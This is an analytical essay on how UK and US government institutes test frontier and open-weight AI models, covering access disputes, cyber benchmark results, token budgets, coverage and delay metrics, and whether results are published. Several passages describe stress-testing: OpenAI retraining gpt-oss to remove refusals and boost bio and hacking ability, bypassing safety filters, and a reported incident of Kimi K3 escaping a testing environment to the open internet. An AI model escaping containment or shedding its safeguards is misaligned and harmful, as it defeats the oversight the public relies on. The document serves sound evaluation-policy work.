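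Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking commitments made at an international summit in 2024. Google replied that it was honoring the commitments and that UK AISI had tested the model at issue. According to Fortune, the parliamentarians also asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. This would stop a developer from postponing tests by calling a release an experiment.

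Outsiders often can't tell whether the institute got a model in time. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had shared their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

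The best-documented refusal came that September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations had access. ITPro's claim that this was a first for Anthropic is easier to defend than the Financial Times' broader claim that it was the first major model kept from the institute before launch. The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicts the broader claim, which The Next Web repeats in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

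A likely reason emerged three weeks later. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. One official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Either American testers had already finished testing GPT-6 Astra, or officials applied the policy less evenly than they suggested.

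The administration then changed its mind, as The Straits Times reported on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the same day that early access would continue. He was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but he also warned in Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

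Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, told followers that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. A British law could put pressure on developers that sell in Britain, but it couldn't stop Washington from forbidding an American company to comply. The June directive showed that this could happen. It cut off even cyber defenders in partner countries for nearly three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

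An American review can leave Britain with little or no time to test a model before launch just by coming first. Others lose out too, because UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, according to the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. UK AISI also can't use a closed model it hasn't tested as a reference when it measures how far open-weight models have caught up.

### Two routes to an open-weight model

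Testers can get an open-weight model without an agreement. If the developer launches it as a service first, testers can use it like any other customer. After the developer releases the weights, testers can download them. The two kinds of access allow different tests.

| Route | Earliest start | What testers can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a closed developer | Before release, if the developer agrees | Test versions with fewer safeguards, including in classified settings | Developer decides what to share and when |
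| Public service | At launch | Test the model as customers get it | Developer can see prompts, restrict use and change the model |
| Downloaded weights | When the developer publishes them | Test in private, repeat tests exactly, remove refusals and retrain | Needs hardware, and comes too late to stop publication |

Testing an open-weight model through the developer's public service gives testers a chance to warn the developer before it publishes the weights. Otherwise, they have that chance only if the developer shares the weights privately. But every prompt passes through the developer's servers, so testers risk revealing their secret test questions. The developer could also recognise their accounts and serve them a more cautious version of the model. A shortage of computing power, which forced Moonshot to turn away new subscribers in July, can make long tests slow or impossible.

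A published timetable makes the route more useful. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said the weights would follow on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Testers therefore knew from the start that they had 12 days before the weights came out.

After publication, testers can keep everything on their own machines, though this is demanding for a model as large as Kimi K3, which needs at least ten data-centre chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says the model uses the company's own designs for attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of a text to one another. Testers therefore need software that supports those designs, and a faulty installation could lower the scores without anyone noticing. They can also rent the model from an independent host. In its study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, AISI avoided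 the developers' own services and so kept its private tasks away from them.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 through its public service. They published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

ExploitBench's 41 tasks measure how far a model gets in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. The early stages include making the program crash. Later, the model has to read and write the program's memory, redirect what the program does next, and finally make it run any code, which gives an attacker control of the target. The agencies also ran The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack.

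| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks ending in full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The American score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's 32% includes credit for partial progress, so it doesn't mean that the model broke into a third of the targets. The model took full control in none of the 41 tasks, but a model that can do so up to about 9% of the time could plausibly fail all 41.

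Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. If Kimi K3 and the best model were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to one only about 2% of the time, so the American lead is probably real. But UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the single success that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

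The agencies blamed their narrow choice of tests on "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they didn't explain. The overall cyber score was therefore based only on ExploitBench. According to NIST, CAISI had tested Kimi K2 Thinking much more broadly, on software engineering, science and mathematics as well as cyber.

The narrow test may have made Kimi K3 look weaker than it was. Its ExploitBench score was 42% of the American average, but on the network it got 60% as far. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the steps differ in difficulty, but a score that included both might have narrowed the gap. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights. UK AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were released. The agencies updated their joint assessment on 12 August, but the overall score still came from one benchmark.

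### Safeguards on or off

The agencies turned off system-level safeguards, such as filters, for the American models but not for Kimi K3. This unequal treatment suits a comparison of capability, because the American results would otherwise have reflected the filters as much as the models' skill. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't interfere, so leaving them on probably made little difference.

The results are a poor measure of risk to the public, because customers of the American models have to deal with the filters. If a model's usefulness to an ordinary attacker is its ExploitBench score multiplied by the share of the work its safeguards let through, the leading American models would be less useful than Kimi K3 once their safeguards blocked more than 58% of the work (1 − 32.2/76.2). The true share isn't known, and an attacker who found a reliable way past the filters would get nearly the full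 76%. But ranking the models by what most people can get from them could easily reverse the ranking by capability.

Scores with safeguards off still show what a thief could do with stolen weights, and roughly what a trusted partner could do with a version like Mythos 5.1, which ITPro describes as having relaxed safeguards. They also indicate what the next open-weight models may be able to do within months. To estimate the risk from the public today, an evaluator would have to test the closed model again with its safeguards on and record how much effort it takes to get past them.

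Occasional refusals by open-weight models are mostly a nuisance to testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's short tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a program functions without its source code. The institute tried again a few times until the model complied.

### Equal effort and equal budgets

A fair comparison also needs the same limit on how long each model can run. UK AISI gave every model 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks and 100 million per run on the simulated network. Otherwise, a model could score higher just because the testers let it run longer.

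Models given the same number of tokens can still cost very different amounts to run. A criminal is more likely to have a fixed budget than a fixed number of tokens, and the same money would buy far more attempts with V4 Pro than with a leading closed model. Reporting results at equal cost as well would help in judging misuse. Extra attempts are more useful in some attacks than others. Someone searching public code for flaws can fail hundreds of times without consequences, but repeated failures on a live network are likely to set off alarms.

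Elicitation is harder to equalise. Testers can give every model the same tools and instructions, but these may suit one model better than another. They can instead spend the same number of staff hours getting the best out of each model, which is closer to what an attacker would do but harder for others to reproduce. UK AISI's July study did no such tuning, so it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

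### Testing what an attacker could make

Testing an open-weight model only as released may miss much of what it could do after retraining. OpenAI accepts this in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which says that developers should test the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company did so before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025.

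OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then played that attacker by further training the larger of the two gpt-oss models with the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without noticeably harming its other abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find mistakes inserted by another model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles and let it browse the web, but blocked websites that contained solutions.

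Retraining made a large difference in biology. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. An evaluator that tested only the released model would have learned almost nothing about its knowledge from those questions. Part of the improvement came from removing the refusals and part from new skill, especially in using the browser. But the retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

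Retraining barely helped with hacking. The model's improvement on professional-level puzzles was smaller than the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

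OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. OpenAI's safety group concluded that even the retrained model stayed below High, and the company released gpt-oss.

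The study also found that retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but only by a small margin. Its true lead was probably even smaller, because Wallace and colleagues hadn't retrained its rivals. But they may have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve, since their training data was limited and their tools were basic. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio's results offer some outside support.

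To remove dangerous material from training, OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets used for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut. This suggests that a partial cut achieves little, which is consistent with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filters removed nearly all of the relevant text.

The hacking result may not hold for newer models. Retraining did little for gpt-oss because it lacked the general ability to carry out a long attack, but Kimi K3 and its successor can sometimes complete one. Specialist training could improve models like these more, especially if it restored skills that the developer had tried to leave out.

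Later government tests, including those of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, have mostly examined models as released. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of UK AISI's cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, but retraining it on attack techniques might have raised its scores.

Retraining every open-weight model on the scale of OpenAI's study would use up much of a government team's time and computing power. Removing the refusals takes far less of both, and testers could do it routinely. They could then reserve retraining for models that come close to a dangerous level, where a modest improvement could matter most.

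## Checking afterwards whether the right models were tested

An evaluator can run every test well and still test the wrong models. Three measures help show afterwards whether this happened. Coverage is the share of the most capable models that the evaluator tested. Delay is the number of days from a model's release to the published result. A miss is a model the evaluator skipped that later proved dangerous.

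### What the measures depend on

Coverage depends heavily on which models count as the most capable. CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 included scores for three closed American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and OpenAI had then released GPT-5.6, but the report included scores for none of these. Its coverage was therefore complete if measured against the first three models and zero if measured against the newer ones. Anyone judging an evaluator should choose the list of models, for example the top ten on a public index on a chosen date, before checking which ones the evaluator tested.

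Misses are harder to count, because someone has to discover that an untested model is dangerous. If nobody else examines the models an evaluator skips, the evaluator will appear to have no misses. A miss also doesn't prove bad judgement. If an evaluator skips 20 models and correctly gives each a 5% chance of being dangerous, it should expect one miss. It can check its judgement by recording an estimate for every candidate and comparing the estimates with what later tests find. If 15% of the models it rated at 5% prove dangerous, its estimates are too low. This works only if it tests some low-ranked models at random, since otherwise it learns nothing about the models it rejected.

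AISI may have overlooked DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. In December 2026, AISI described Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on its new ranges. But V4.1-Flash had already scored higher than Kimi on a hacking test by Moonshot, Kimi's developer. One test by a rival company is weak evidence, and AISI may have tested V4.1-Flash privately, but its published comparison covered only Kimi and Mythos 5.

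### How long results took

| Model | Access | Release date | Official result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | January 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open-weight | 6 November 2025 | CAISI, 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | By 24 April 2026 | CAISI, 1 May 2026 | At least 7 days |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 16 June 2026 | CAISI, 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
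| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 16 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 23 October 2026 | UK AISI, 8 December 2026 | 46 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | By 25 April 2026 | UK AISI, 30 April 2026 | At least 5 days |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | By 31 May 2026 | CAISI, 17 July 2026 (for comparison) | At least 47 days |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 9 June 2026 | UK AISI, 8 December 2026 (for comparison) | 182 days |

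The release dates marked "by" are the days raesene (2026) added the models to a set of hacking tests in *Pentest Tests*, so the true delays may be slightly longer.

The most important date for an open-weight model is the day its weights are released. Kimi K3 is the only one of the six whose testers published a result before anyone could download it, four days ahead of Moonshot's deadline. Testers published the result for Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 days after its weights were released.

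Part of the delay can come after the testing. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days and took nine more to publish it. The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, the day the report came out, so someone was still editing it that day.

CAISI ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro and published the results within about a week of the model's release, so a quick result can be broader than the one for Kimi K3.

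The figures for closed models are less informative. AISI's result for GPT-5.5 came so soon after the release that AISI had probably tested the model beforehand. The 182-day figure for Mythos 5 is based on when AISI compared Kimi against it, which may be long after AISI first tested Mythos 5.

The table includes only published tests. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, far more than it had made public, so a model missing from the table may have been tested thoroughly or not at all.

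Average delays are also misleading because they leave out models that never get a result. An evaluator that reports on five leading models after 30 days each and ignores five others has an average delay of 30 days. A fairer measure is the share of leading models with a published result within 30 days of release, which would be 50% for this evaluator. Of the six open-weight models in the table, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 had a result within 30 days. Even this sample favours evaluators, because every model in it eventually got a result.

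### How selection goes wrong

An evaluator may overlook a developer until it has caught up with the leaders. A long wait for the first result, followed by much shorter waits, suggests that this happened. DeepSeek fits this pattern, since the wait was about eight months for R1 and about a week for V4 Pro. Poor selection can't be blamed for the whole delay, because CAISI was given the task of evaluating adversary systems only in June 2025. But there was some warning, because DeepSeek had published a detailed technical report on V3 the month before it released R1.

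Relying on voluntary access creates a different bias, because companies that refuse to cooperate can drop out of the record. The sign is a gap in the tests of closed models after a dispute over access. For example, UK AISI had no pre-release test of Mythos 5.1 around the time of the White House request reported by Deccan Chronicle. An evaluator can hide this problem, even from itself, by calculating coverage only among companies that have signed agreements.

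Evaluators may also choose models because they are in the news. One sign would be that they test famous models repeatedly before testing equally capable but obscure ones. The evidence on CAISI is mixed. It tested DeepSeek after a wave of publicity, and the commerce secretary used the results to warn against foreign AI. But it also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which, according to CAISI, had a tenth as many downloads a month after release as DeepSeek-R1 did.

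All the model evaluations on NIST's list of CAISI news for 2026 are of Chinese models. This could reflect which models CAISI chooses to test, or only which results it publishes. CAISI has agreements with American developers and has tested unreleased models, so it evidently tests some American models without reporting on them. Outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart without a list of everything it tested.

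The last common failure is not retesting a model after it has been updated. AISI avoided this with Mythos Preview by testing a newer version in May 2026, a month after the model's launch. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, a rise at least that large would still occur by chance about 18% of the time. Stronger evidence of improvement is that the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

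### When to test a model again

An update is the most obvious reason for a retest, even if the name stays the same. A short rerun can show whether a full retest is worthwhile, but it will catch only large changes. Suppose the original score has a margin of error of 28 points on CAISI's scale, and the evaluator gives the updated model a 40-task test with a margin of 108 points. The margin on the difference between the two scores is:

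√(28² + 108²) ≈ 112 points

A gain of 112 points nearly doubles a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's R1-0528 update would have stood out, because its rise on Cybench was equivalent to about 175 points. An update that raised the odds by half would add about 70 points and could easily go unnoticed.

A model can become more dangerous just by becoming cheaper. Suppose each attempt by Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $42, which is Martin's figure for a successful attempt, and one attempt in ten succeeds, as on the harder of the two ranges the model finished. An attacker with $420 can then afford ten attempts and has a 65% chance of at least one success. If the price falls by three-quarters, the same $420 buys 40 attempts, and the chance rises to more than 98%.

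An evaluator can work this out from the old results and needs a new test only when lower prices let attackers run the model for longer than the testers did. That may happen often. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model's performance improved as AISI raised the token budget to 100 million, and it seemed likely to keep improving beyond that.

Retesting a model may also be worthwhile when its developer publishes the weights and evaluators have tested it only as a service, or when better scaffolds become available.

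An incident can also reveal a risk that the original test didn't measure. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment in August and reached the open internet. The July assessment had focused on how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. Repeating it would do little to show how likely the model is to break out of its limits, so the retest should include different tasks.

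With hundreds of old models and updates in circulation, an evaluator can't follow up all these changes. It makes sense to prioritize models that came close to a dangerous level in their first test. A large price cut on a model that failed at the first step of every attack is probably harmless.

### The limits on CAISI's reports

Outsiders can apply these measures only to what an evaluator publishes, so the pause in CAISI's public reports makes its choices harder to judge. The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar reported the pause on 9 June 2026.

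According to Gizmodo, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who ordered the pause. It came amid fears that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was still supposed to test models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI already did, so the pause may have been as much about rivalry between agencies as about secrecy.

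CAISI nevertheless published two assessments in July, but they contained less than earlier ones. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the AI Action Plan. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship, whereas the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation had one. Under the plan, CAISI was to publish such results only "as appropriate", so it may have been free to leave them out.

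The Kimi K3 assessment also did not name the American models it used for comparison (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The GLM-5.2 report, published six days earlier, had named its American comparison models. Without the names, readers can't look up the American models' release dates to calculate how many months Kimi K3 was behind.

The US centre for AI safety was still publishing work on methods in November 2026, even if it had stopped publishing assessments of particular models. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from the same month, was therefore too broad in saying that the centre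 had stopped publishing its research.

A small budget and unstable leadership, as well as politics, may explain the thin record. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and by November it had gone months without a permanent director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April. His successor resigned in July.

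Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that the connection will bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right. Closer political control would be most worrying if it affected which models the centre tested, because outsiders would have no way of noticing.

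### The case for and against disclosure

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. His office argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Brand and Lambert needed CAISI's published individual scores to show that three benchmarks accounted for most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag.

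The security argument against publishing is serious. Criminals, as well as defenders, could learn from AISI's December report that a free model could break into a simulated company network. But criminals can try a downloadable model for themselves, and many defenders would not know to prepare without a warning. When a closed model has an unfixed weakness in its safeguards, however, the evaluator should tell the developer first and publish later.

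An evaluator that publishes could also lose access to unreleased models. Developers share them voluntarily, and may share fewer if publication could spoil a launch with a bad result or reveal their plans to competitors. This risk is a good reason to delay publication until after release, but a weak reason never to publish.

Outsiders could check which models an evaluator tested, and how promptly, without seeing the results, which are the subject of much of the dispute. They would need only a register of the tested models, with the dates when each was released, when the evaluator got access and when testing finished. The evaluator could leave out scores and test questions, and add each closed model some months after its launch. A developer might use the register to work out which kinds of model escape testing, but it would be studying choices made months earlier.

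Finding models that should have been tested but weren't would also require seeing the evaluator's estimates for the models it turned down. Those estimates could embarrass companies and help attackers, so it would be better to show them to a legislative committee or an official auditor with security clearance than to the public. A voluntary promise to disclose might not be enough. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration withheld key documents about its framework despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy.
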